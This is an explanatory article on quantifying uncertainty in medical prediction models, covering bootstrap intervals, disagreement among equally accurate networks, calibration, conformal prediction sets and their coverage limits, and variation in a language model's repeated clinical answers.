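### When the range crosses a treatment threshold

A wide interval matters most when it includes risks that call for different treatment. The second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025), a pair of papers on planning model studies, gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when the ten-year risk of heart disease reaches 0.1. An interval from 0.3 to 0.95 may be acceptable because every value in it supports treatment. An interval from 0.05 to 0.3 is narrower but may be less acceptable because it includes risks on both sides of 0.1, which leaves the treatment decision unclear. The first part describes software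 that estimates these intervals before a study begins, so that developers can recruit enough patients.

In the 500-patient heart attack model, some patients with an originally predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below a threshold of 0.1 under another model. In the full dataset, only patients very close to the threshold had a substantial chance of crossing it.

*Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (Butler, Spirtos and colleagues, 2026) applied these checks to a model built from data on 6,021 English children. The model uses information available around the time of birth to predict poor mental health at age seven. Its average MAPE was 0.008. For a child with an original predicted risk of 0.2, the prediction ranged from 0.10 to 0.30 when the model was rebuilt, which was always above the 0.08 threshold for high risk.

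A stable model can still miss most of the cases it should find. Butler and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.66, and at the 0.08 threshold the model missed 210 of the 304 children who went on to have poor mental health. The MAPE is also low partly because the predicted risks are low. The median prediction was 0.04, so an average change of 0.008 is a fifth of a typical child's predicted risk.

Accounting for model uncertainty can also change the point estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. A logistic regression equation gives him a risk of 0.051, which favours a biopsy, but the mean of his bootstrap predictions is 0.047, which is below his threshold.

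Decision theory explains why the mean is the right figure to use. A threshold of 0.05 implies that the man considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the harm of an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1, the expected gain from having a biopsy at risk *p* is

19*p* − (1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 1.

The formula gives a gain of 0.02 at a risk of 0.051 and a loss of 0.06 at a risk of 0.047. It is linear in *p*, so averaging it over all the plausible risks gives the same answer as using the mean risk, and the width of the interval doesn't affect the choice.

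The reversal is real but matters little in practice, because a man this close to his own threshold loses little whichever option he takes. The example is a good reason for developers to account for uncertainty when they calculate the point estimate, but a weaker reason to show the man an interval.

### Changing the method as well as the patients

The standard bootstrap varies only the sample of patients, and Barreñada and colleagues call the resulting spread estimation uncertainty. In their ovarian cancer study, they combined 33 versions of the modelling method, six ways of defining measurements and handling missing data, and three source hospitals into 594 scenarios. They trained 100 models for each scenario at each sample size, partly with synthetic records generated from real ones.

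| What varied | Patients in each training set | Average width of one woman's 95% range | Average share of models that disagreed with the majority about surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Sample, method, measurements and hospital | 400 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Sample, method, measurements and hospital | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% |

With 10,000 patients, bootstrapping one model would give a reassuringly narrow interval for a patient's predicted risk, even though other reasonable choices by the developers could have led to a very different prediction.

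Riley, Pate and colleagues considered having the bootstrap choose at random from several modelling methods, but concluded that this is usually unnecessary or uninformative. They aim to check one chosen method in one population, so it makes sense for them to isolate the variation that more data would reduce. A patient has more reason to care about the total variation, including variation from the choice of method. The stability of one team's model matters little to her if it predicts a risk of 0.30 and another competent team's model would have predicted 0.05.

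The total in Barreñada and colleagues' study is uncertain. Some of the 59,400 models trained on 10,000 patients had no clinical usefulness on the test patients, and a hospital that checked them might have rejected them, which would narrow the range. But all the models used the same six predictors, and different choices could have widened the range.

### Random seeds and equally accurate models

Predictive multiplicity is the variation in predictions among models that perform about equally well. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) traces the term to Marx and colleagues in 2020. Unlike bootstrap variation, it can occur among models trained on the same patients. For example, two neural networks trained on the same images can differ because of the random seed, a number that determines their random starting values.

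Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured this effect in medical images. They trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design, changing only the random starting values of the final layer. They chose this over bootstrapping, which they regard as largely infeasible for modern machine learning because training even one network can take a lot of computation. In all, they trained 1,500 networks on abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

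To measure agreement on one image, the researchers used the probability that two networks picked at random give the same diagnosis. If *n<sub>c</sub>* of *M* networks choose diagnosis *c*, this probability is

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *n<sub>c</sub>*(*n<sub>c</sub>* − 1) / [*M*(*M* − 1)].

If 45 of 50 networks classify a breast lump as benign and five as malignant, the share of pairs of networks that agree is (45 × 44 + 5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or about 0.82. Lockfisch and colleagues rescale this share to run from 0 (the greatest possible disagreement) to 1 (all the networks agree).

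The share of images without full agreement ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. One dissenting network out of 50 was enough for an image to count, so the 50% figure does not mean that half the diagnoses were arbitrary. The breast ultrasound dataset was also small, with 546 training images and 156 test images. Still, the diagnosis for some of these patients would have depended on a random number.

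The networks described as "equally valid" may have differed in quality. On breast ultrasound, the accuracy of networks with the same design differed by up to 16%, but Lockfisch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. With so few test images, that is weak evidence that the networks were equally good. A more sensitive test, which compared the networks image by image, detected more differences. On abdominal CT scans, for example, only 12% of the alternative networks of one design were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

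More accurate networks tended to agree more. Switching to a larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasound by 4.4 percentage points and the share of images with full agreement by 12.8 points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and overall agreement barely changed, but about 5% of cases switched between stable and unstable. A hospital that updated its software could therefore change which patients receive arbitrary predictions without seeing any change in the average.

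Disagreement can also help developers estimate how often a network is wrong. If the networks are well calibrated as a group, the rate at which two of them disagree roughly equals their error rate. Developers can count disagreements without knowing the correct diagnoses, which makes this useful in a new hospital. But similar overall rates do not guarantee that the networks will disagree about the images they get wrong.

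Developers can adjust competing models so that they agree. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, an algorithm called Reconcile made the models' predictions almost identical. This would spare patients some arbitrary differences, but agreement produced this way is not independent evidence that the shared prediction is correct.

### The dispute over intervals around a risk

Statisticians disagree about whether a predicted probability needs an interval. Gerds and Kattan argue in their 2021 textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models* that confidence intervals around predicted probabilities are of limited use, mainly because they are hard to interpret. As Riley and colleagues relay the argument, a risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty about whether the patient will die, and a patient given a range around it also has to understand how uncertain the 30% itself is.

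Kattan once recommended giving each patient a range, from 10 percentage points below the prediction to 10 above. The recommendation appears in the instructions for his 1998 chart for predicting whether prostate cancer will return after surgery, which he reproduces in *Technology and Medical Decision Making*, a set of lecture slides. The range was equally wide for everyone, so it could not show which predictions came from too little data. For a man with the best prediction on the chart, a 96% chance of staying free of cancer, the range would have reached 106%, which is impossible.

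The mathematics supports Gerds and Kattan when the question concerns one patient and one decision. Suppose a model's estimate for a type of patient has mean *p* and variance Var(*p*), and *m* such patients arrive. The variance in the number who die is

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1) × Var(*p*).

For a single patient, *m* is 1 and the second term is zero, so the width of the interval doesn't affect the uncertainty about whether that patient will die. This is why the two patients with a 30% risk, one assessed from 40,000 similar people and the other from 20, face the same odds as far as anyone can tell.

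The width of the interval matters a great deal for a group. Among 100 future patients of either type, the expected number of deaths is 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 when the risk estimate comes from 40,000 people and about 11.2 when it comes from 20. An error in the estimated risk affects every patient of that type, so it does not cancel out across patients. A hospital or regulator deciding whether to adopt the model therefore needs the interval, even if an individual patient does not.

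In *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (2023), Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argued that the patient's doctor also needs to know how uncertain the prediction is. A patient may ask "Are you sure?", and a tool that is accurate on average cannot reliably supply the answer. Like Hekler and Buettner, they want doctors to know why a prediction is uncertain. They prefer conformal prediction, which produces a list of possible diagnoses. *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, extends the argument to defence and banking.

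The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. Banerji and colleagues give the example of a model whose own score for a migraine diagnosis is 95%, but a poorly trained model can give a high score to a wrong diagnosis. Gerds and Kattan's argument works best for a probability that is already well calibrated. If the 95% is badly calibrated, the patient needs a better probability first. Banerji and colleagues also present no experiment in which doctors made better decisions after seeing the uncertainty of an individual patient's prediction.

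Riley and colleagues take a position between the two. They want models to report uncertainty but do not recommend that doctors show it to every patient by default. In one of their examples, a man has a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decide against a biopsy given those numbers, but a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more information, since finding a cancer early could add many years to his life.

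This position fits the mathematics best. Whether to have a biopsy depends on the mean risk, but a patient can often find out more before deciding. A wide interval shows that a better model could change the recommendation, but not that another test on the patient would help. A test may be worth doing even when the interval is narrow, because it can reveal something the model left out.

To follow the recommendation, a hospital must calculate intervals for new patients, which it can't do with the usual equation or web calculator alone. It also needs the bootstrap models, the original data or a table showing how precisely the developers estimated the weights. Riley and colleagues ask developers to publish this information.

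Riley and colleagues also give an example of how intervals can reveal less reliable predictions for a minority group. A model by Fanconi and colleagues predicts whether cancer patients will need urgent care after starting chemotherapy, and its predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

### Stable predictions that are wrong

A model trained on biased data can give stable but wrong predictions. Suppose a hospital's records miss half of all deaths after discharge, so a group with a true risk of 10% appears to have a risk of 5%. With records of 40,000 such patients, the 95% interval would run from about 4.8% to 5.2%. Every bootstrap sample comes from the same records, so every rebuilt model would also underestimate the risk. Adding more patients from the same source would narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

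Missing patients cause a similar problem. In Butler and colleagues' study, the families who dropped out or had incomplete data had slightly higher rates of childhood mental health problems and of smoking in pregnancy. About 99% of the children who remained were White. The bootstrap resamples only the children who remained, so its good results are weak evidence of how the model would perform for the others. Riley, Pate and colleagues warn that small, unrepresentative samples can make predictions look more stable than they are.

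Lockfisch and colleagues' imaging study found the same limit without simulation. For some images, all 50 networks agreed on the wrong diagnosis. Combining several networks reduced disagreement on chest X-rays but left some of these shared errors in place. Such errors are confident by this measure, and training another 50 networks on the same images would probably not reveal them.

Checking the predictions against outcomes in new patients can reveal such errors, at least for groups. Riley and colleagues show a test of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among women with a predicted risk of 20%, the 95% interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%. The gap could be due to chance or to a difference between the new patients and those in the training data. Resampling the original data would not have revealed such a difference.

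## Confidence scores and prediction sets with a stated coverage

Developers also test image classifiers by comparing their predictions with outcomes. Most classifiers give each diagnosis a confidence score between 0 and 1 that looks like the probability that the diagnosis is correct. Developers can correct these scores when they are wrong on average. They can also replace the single diagnosis with a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses that contains the true one in a chosen share of cases.

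### How a classifier computes its confidence

A neural network first calculates a raw score for each diagnosis. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the raw score for diagnosis *k*, its softmax score is

exp(*z<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*).

Suppose a network sorts skin lesions into moles, benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths), basal cell carcinomas and melanomas. For one lesion the raw scores are 3, 1, 0 and 2, in that order. The softmax scores are 0.64, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.24, so the network's diagnosis is a mole and its confidence is 0.64.

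The formula does not ensure that 64% of such diagnoses are correct. Doubling all four raw scores would keep the diagnoses in the same order but raise the confidence to 0.86.

Training tends to inflate the raw scores in this way. It adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the softmax score for the true diagnosis. If the lesion is a mole, doubling the raw scores cuts the penalty from 0.44 to 0.15. When a large network already classifies almost every training image correctly, training can keep lowering the penalty by making the network more confident. The network makes more mistakes on new images, so the extra confidence is no longer justified.

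In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that during one network's training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks also tended to be more overconfident, though they did not claim that size was the cause.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows whether confidence matches accuracy. The developer groups test cases by confidence, then plots the share of correct diagnoses in each group against the group's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal when the classifier is calibrated and below the diagonal when it is overconfident.

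The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. If group *m* contains *n<sub>m</sub>* of the *n* cases,

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (*n<sub>m</sub>*/*n*) × |accuracy<sub>*m*</sub> − confidence<sub>*m*</sub>|.

Here is an invented test on 1,000 images:

| Confidence group | Images | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
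| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07. Despite this seemingly small value, a doctor who took the confidence scores at face value would expect 15 wrong diagnoses in the most confident group, but there are 45.

A classifier with a low ECE can still be poor at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, trained classifiers on top of three existing image networks to detect diabetic eye disease that needs referral. They used 3,662 photographs from India for development and 1,744 from France for testing. On the French images, the classifier with the lowest ECE (0.086) also had the lowest AUC (0.70), while the one with an AUC of 0.92 had an ECE of 0.109. The weaker classifier's probabilities clustered near the middle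 of the scale, where they were roughly right on average but differed little between sick and healthy patients.

For this reason, Poyrazer and colleagues recommend the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). It penalises poor calibration and poor separation, and it correctly favoured the classifier with the higher AUC, by 0.127 to 0.185.

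A model that is well calibrated across a dataset can still be poorly calibrated for individual patients. *Automated error localisation and correction techniques for deep-learning-based segmentation*, a paper on software that outlines structures on MRI scans, cites earlier work in which a well-calibrated network had large calibration errors on individual patients' images.

### Recalibration

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. The developer divides every raw score by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying the softmax function. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest average penalty on cases held back from training. In the skin example, a temperature of 2 would undo the doubling and lower the confidence from 0.86 back to 0.64.

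Most published temperatures are above 1, which lowers confidence. *DUET-Net*, a brain tumour classifier, needed temperatures of 1.28 to 1.48 on three datasets, and on the worst of them the ECE fell from 0.072 to 0.023. But the retinal scan classifier in *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* was underconfident, and a temperature of 0.858 reduced its ECE from 0.079 to 0.039.

These improvements may not hold at another hospital. After temperature scaling, Poyrazer and colleagues' classifiers had ECEs of 0.014 to 0.022 on the Indian images. With the same temperatures, the ECEs on the French images were 0.086 to 0.149, and confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the scale. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) found that networks that were worse calibrated before recalibration generally remained worse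 afterwards, so recalibration did not make up for a poor choice of network.

Temperature scaling has a more basic limit as a safety measure. It applies the same correction to every case, so it never changes which diagnosis comes first. In a yes-or-no task, it also leaves patients in the same order of confidence. A missed cancer with the 900th lowest confidence among 1,000 patients still has the 900th lowest after scaling. The displayed confidence is more accurate overall, but it does not direct the doctor to different patients.

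### Ensembles and random dropout

Developers can compare several predictions for the same image to get a signal that can change how patients are ranked. They can do this with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting values. The average of the networks' softmax scores serves as the confidence, and the spread indicates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks each give one lesion a 0.5 probability of being malignant. For another lesion, they give 0.02, 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 and 0.98. The average is 0.5 for both lesions. The first lesion is ambiguous under every network, while the prediction for the second depends on which network the hospital uses.

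Random dropout gives a similar spread from a single network. When training many networks, developers switch off a random share of the internal units at each step, which makes the network less dependent on any one unit. They normally leave all the units on when the network makes predictions. If they continue to switch units off at random and run the same image 30 times, they get 30 slightly different answers.

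An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation per image as one network, and dropout needs a separate run for each answer. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which such methods did not consistently beat the plain confidence of a single network. Networks trained on the same images can also make the same mistake, as in Lockfisch and colleagues' study.

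### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns any of these confidence measures into a prediction set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside *n* calibration cases with known diagnoses, none of which the classifier saw in training.
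2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the softmax score of its true diagnosis. A high score means that the classifier gave the truth little weight.
3. Choose α, the share of misses to tolerate. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold *q*.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a softmax score of at least 1 − *q*.

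In an example with 19 calibration cases, the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.66, 0.82 and 0.93. For a 90% target, α is 0.1 and the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th score, *q*, is 0.82, so the set includes every diagnosis with a softmax score of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. For a 95% target, the rank is 19, *q* is 0.93 and the cut-off falls to 0.07.

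| Patient | Mole | Keratosis | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | 90% set | 95% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Mole | Mole |
| B | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.29 | Mole, melanoma, keratosis | Mole, melanoma, keratosis |
| C | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | Mole | Mole, melanoma, keratosis |

If patient C has a melanoma, the 90% set is a confident error, because a set with one diagnosis signals low uncertainty. The 95% set includes melanoma but gives the doctor three diagnoses to consider. A 99% target would require the score at rank 20, but there are only 19 scores. The threshold is then infinite, as *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* explains, so every set contains all four diagnoses.

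The method assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, as if the records had been shuffled. A new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among the 19 calibration scores and itself. The 90% set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that score is among the lowest 18, and the chance of that is 18 in 20.

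This argument holds even if the softmax scores are uncalibrated or meaningless. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach their target coverage, but they would be long, arbitrary lists. So the evidence of a good classifier is how short the sets are at 95% coverage, not the coverage itself.

Huang and Razavian found that recalibrating a network did not make its prediction sets smaller. In a yes-or-no task, temperature scaling cannot change the sets, because it keeps the scores in the same order and the threshold moves with them.

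### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). It is an average over all the calibration sets the developers could have drawn and all the patients who could arrive next, so it does not apply separately to women, to people with melanoma or to an individual patient.

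The 95% guarantee applies to the average over all patients. Among those whose prediction set contains diseases B and D, the share who have either disease could be 99% or 60%, as long as the average over everyone reaches 95%. Even supporters of the method can blur this distinction. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a patient with this set and explains that he has one of the two diseases with 95% probability, which the guarantee does not support.

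For rare and serious diseases, this gap can be as wide as possible. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a melanoma, and the sets never include melanoma but always contain the true diagnosis for the other 980. Coverage is then 98%, so a hospital that asked for 95% would conclude that the system exceeded its target, even though the sets missed every melanoma. The sets could still miss every melanoma and reach exactly 95% by covering only 96.9% of the other patients.

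Tests on medical data show a milder form of this. Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers on images of seven skin conditions and used 500 images to calibrate the prediction sets. The sets met their coverage target overall, but exceeded it for common moles and fell short of it for every other condition, including melanoma. They used adaptive prediction sets, which add diagnoses, starting with the most likely, until their combined softmax score reaches a threshold. The melanoma result is more discouraging because, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, this variant is meant to avoid under-covering hard cases.

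*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where the output is a range of values instead of a list of diagnoses. Coverage was too high for the easy-to-predict majority and too low for high-risk groups such as carriers of the APOE4 gene variant. The two errors cancelled out in the overall figure.

Prediction sets with high coverage can also add very little to the classifier's first choice. If that choice is right for 95% of patients, sets containing only that choice already meet a 95% target. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the great majority of sets contained one cell type. Such sets offer no alternatives when the first choice is wrong, which is when a doctor would need them.

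### A separate threshold for each diagnosis

Class-conditional conformal prediction aims for the chosen coverage within each disease. The developers sort the calibration cases by true diagnosis and calculate a threshold for each group. A new patient's set includes every disease whose score passes the threshold for that disease. With a 95% target, about 95 of every 100 patients with melanoma will get a set that includes it, which is much closer to what a worried patient would want to know.

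Suppose the developers find 19 melanomas, and the lowest melanoma softmax score among them is only 0.03. For a 95% target the rank is 19, so that score becomes the cut-off. Every lesion with a melanoma score of 0.03 or more now has melanoma in its prediction set, including the lesions of patients B and C and probably many ordinary moles.

Nineteen melanomas is also the minimum. With 18, the required rank is still 19, so the threshold is infinite and melanoma appears in every set. This satisfies the guarantee but gives the doctor no information. If 2% of patients have a melanoma, finding 19 cases takes about 950 patients. For a disease that affects one patient in 10,000, it would take about 190,000.

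This has worked fairly well in medicine where there are enough cases. *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction* tested it on a model that grades narrowing of the spinal canal. Class-conditional sets reached the stated coverage in every grade, while other methods often fell short on moderate narrowing. The class-conditional sets were also smaller than the other methods' sets, because only the difficult grades needed a lenient threshold.

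Developers can also set thresholds for groups of patients. Bellotti and Zhao used skin images to compare three subgroups defined by age, sex and diagnosis. With standard sets, coverage fell well below the target in the two minority subgroups, one of which was men over 70 with benign keratosis. Separate thresholds brought coverage close to the target in all three subgroups but made the sets larger. The repair in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* also worked for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients.

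*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes the trade-off between short sets and coverage of every class as inherent when many classes are rare. Some researchers therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes sets that reach a target for the unweighted average of coverage across classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. With four diagnoses, sets that always omit melanoma could average at most 75%. But a 95% average would still allow 80% coverage of melanoma if the other three were at 100%.

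*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) assigns thresholds even to classes with no calibration cases. On a benchmark of everyday photographs, it raised the coverage of the worst-covered class by about 6 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 11. This gain is real but too small to rely on to prevent missed melanomas.

### Counting some omissions as worse than others

Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the set contains the truth with a loss, a number that expresses how bad the omission is. The loss can be anything between 0 and 1 that never rises as the sets get longer. Developers choose the shortest sets whose average loss on the calibration cases is at most

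α − (1 − α)/*n*.

The average loss for new patients is then at most α, again assuming exchangeability. With 1,000 calibration cases and an α of 0.1, the average loss on the calibration cases must be no more than 0.0991.

For a skin classifier, the loss could be 1 for omitting a melanoma and, to keep the arithmetic simple, 0 for any other omission. If 2% of patients have a melanoma, an α of 0.01 still allows the sets to miss half of them, because 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Limiting misses to 5% of melanomas requires an α of 0.001. The formula then requires at least 999 calibration patients, and the sets must not miss any melanoma among those 999. About 20 of those patients would have a melanoma, so this method needs about as many melanoma cases as a separate melanoma threshold.

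Risk control is most useful where a prediction can be partly right. Angelopoulos and Bates apply it to software that outlines polyps in the gut. They define the loss as the share of polyp pixels that the outline misses. An average loss of 10% could mean that the software misses a thin edge of each polyp, which is less worrying, or that it outlines nine polyps perfectly and misses the tenth entirely.

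### When the calibration set is small

The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, which is part of its appeal in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the guarantee is misleading. The stated coverage is an average over many calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for every patient. If its calibration cases happened to be easy, the threshold is too strict and coverage stays low until it recalibrates.

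The size of the problem follows from the ranks. With *n* = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th lowest of 100 scores. The share of future patients whose scores fall below it varies from one calibration set to another, and its distribution is known exactly: a Beta distribution with parameters 96 and 5. Its mean is 96/101, or 95.0%, as the guarantee requires. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

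| Calibration cases | Middle 90% of possible coverages | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 85.4% to 99.7% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 91.1% to 98.0% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.8% to 96.1% | Practically zero |

With 100 cases, about 44% of calibration sets would give coverage below the 95% target, though usually not far below. Kladny and colleagues checked the theory on images of colon tissue with a 90% target. When they calibrated on 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% (0.85<sup>10</sup>) that the formula predicts. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

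If a hospital has 1,000 ordinary calibration cases, this criticism does not apply to its overall figure. But if it sets a separate threshold for a disease that affects 2% of patients, it has only about 20 cases for that threshold, which puts it in the first row of the table.

Defenders of conformal prediction have a good reply, which is to ask instead for a guarantee about the one predictor the user has. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose such a guarantee for engineering models in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) provides one by setting the threshold at a stricter rank. With 100 cases, using the 99th lowest score instead of the 96th gives a 96% chance that this threshold covers at least 95% of future patients. Average coverage rises to 98%, so the prediction sets are longer.

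Kladny and colleagues regard guarantees of this kind as meaningful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for overall coverage, since 59 cases are enough to be 95% sure of 95% coverage if the developers use the highest score as the threshold (0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05). Their view is fairer for rare diseases, because finding 59 cases of a disease that affects 2% of patients means screening about 2,950 people. They also say that their argument does not generally apply to some related methods, and they still consider conformal prediction valuable when there are enough calibration cases.

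### Tasks with only two answers

Many medical classifiers answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. The useful sets are then "yes", "no" and "either", and the last one just restates the question. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that very different systems can have the same 90% coverage:

| | Correct single answer | "Either" | Wrong single answer | Share of single answers that are wrong |
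|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| System 2 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 100% |

System 2 is an extreme case, but it shows why a doctor cannot assume that a single answer from a system with 90% coverage is 90% reliable. Some studies have nevertheless kept only the single-answer sets to raise accuracy. Such answers are often more accurate, as they were for the skin images, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence, not to the conformal procedure. They recommend methods that directly control the accuracy of the accepted answers.

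Listing more diagnoses in a prediction set does not always help. Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, and found that most sets contained both. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for abnormal cervical cells with the labels several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

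A prediction set that contains both labels can still be useful if a good follow-up test exists. Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, want clinic staff to treat such a set as a sign that the recording is ambiguous, so that they can retest the patient or refer them for confirmation. Tuberculosis screening suits this approach because a sputum test can resolve the doubt.

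### Patients unlike the calibration cases

Exchangeability fails when the new patients differ systematically from the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained tumour classifiers on tissue images from three clinics and applied them to two others, where the prediction sets no longer reached their target coverage. The guarantee also failed when only the proportions of tumour and normal images changed. A hospital where the disease is more common than in the calibration data could therefore fall below the target coverage even with identical scanners.

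*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a much larger failure. Five models for detecting chronic kidney disease had a coverage target of 90% and reached 80% to 98% on patients from the original dataset. In a stress test on a different set of hospital records, coverage was 21% to 25%. The question was yes or no, so guessing at random would have covered the truth half the time. The study correctly attributes the drop to the difference between the two groups of patients, not to the conformal method. However, a doctor looking at the display would see no sign that the condition for the guarantee no longer held.

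Recalibration can restore coverage, and in the tissue study 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics were enough. If developers know how the patients have changed, they can also reweight the old cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a scan classifier calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, for use where only 5% of patients are infants. Each infant should then count 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 times and each adult 1.9 times. This works only if the chance of disease for a given scan is the same as before, in both infants and adults. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) recommends reweighting and separate thresholds for such shifts, but acknowledges that hidden shifts often violate the guarantee in practice.

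All these repairs need more labelled cases. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a hospital that has them should use them to improve the classifier instead. The choice matters for a rare disease, because 59 extra melanomas in the training data might prevent some of the errors that a better threshold would only flag.

Bellotti and Zhao argue that the fragility of the guarantee is a reason to use the method. Because coverage must hold when patients are exchangeable, a clear shortfall is evidence that the patients have changed and that the model needs rebuilding. An ordinary confidence score has no such built-in test. However, staff can count misses only after they know the true diagnoses, which takes years for some diseases. They can monitor the size of the sets immediately, and a sudden increase would be a reason to investigate. But the sets may not grow if the classifier assigns high confidence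 to wrong diagnoses for the new patients.

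## Variation across repeated answers from language models

Softmax scores and prediction sets need a fixed list of possible diagnoses, which a language model writing free text doesn't have. The model can word the same advice in many ways, it may give different advice when a doctor asks again, and its plan can be dangerous because of something it leaves out. Researchers instead ask the model how confident it is, check how far its repeated answers agree, or calculate semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers vary in meaning.

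Suppose a doctor asks a language model which antibiotic to give a 74-year-old woman who has a bladder infection and takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The doctor asks ten times, each time in a new conversation. Seven answers recommend nitrofurantoin, two recommend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and one recommends ciprofloxacin. In this invented example, nitrofurantoin is the best choice because the other two drugs can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause serious bleeding. A doctor who asked only once would see one fluent answer and no sign that the model could give others.

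### Why the answers vary

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a softmax probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in the answer can lead to a different recommendation.

How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, the same divisor that developers adjust in temperature scaling. Suppose a single token determines which antibiotic the model recommends, and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 0.7 for nitrofurantoin and 0.2 and 0.1 for two alternatives. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Near a temperature of zero, the model would recommend nitrofurantoin almost every time.

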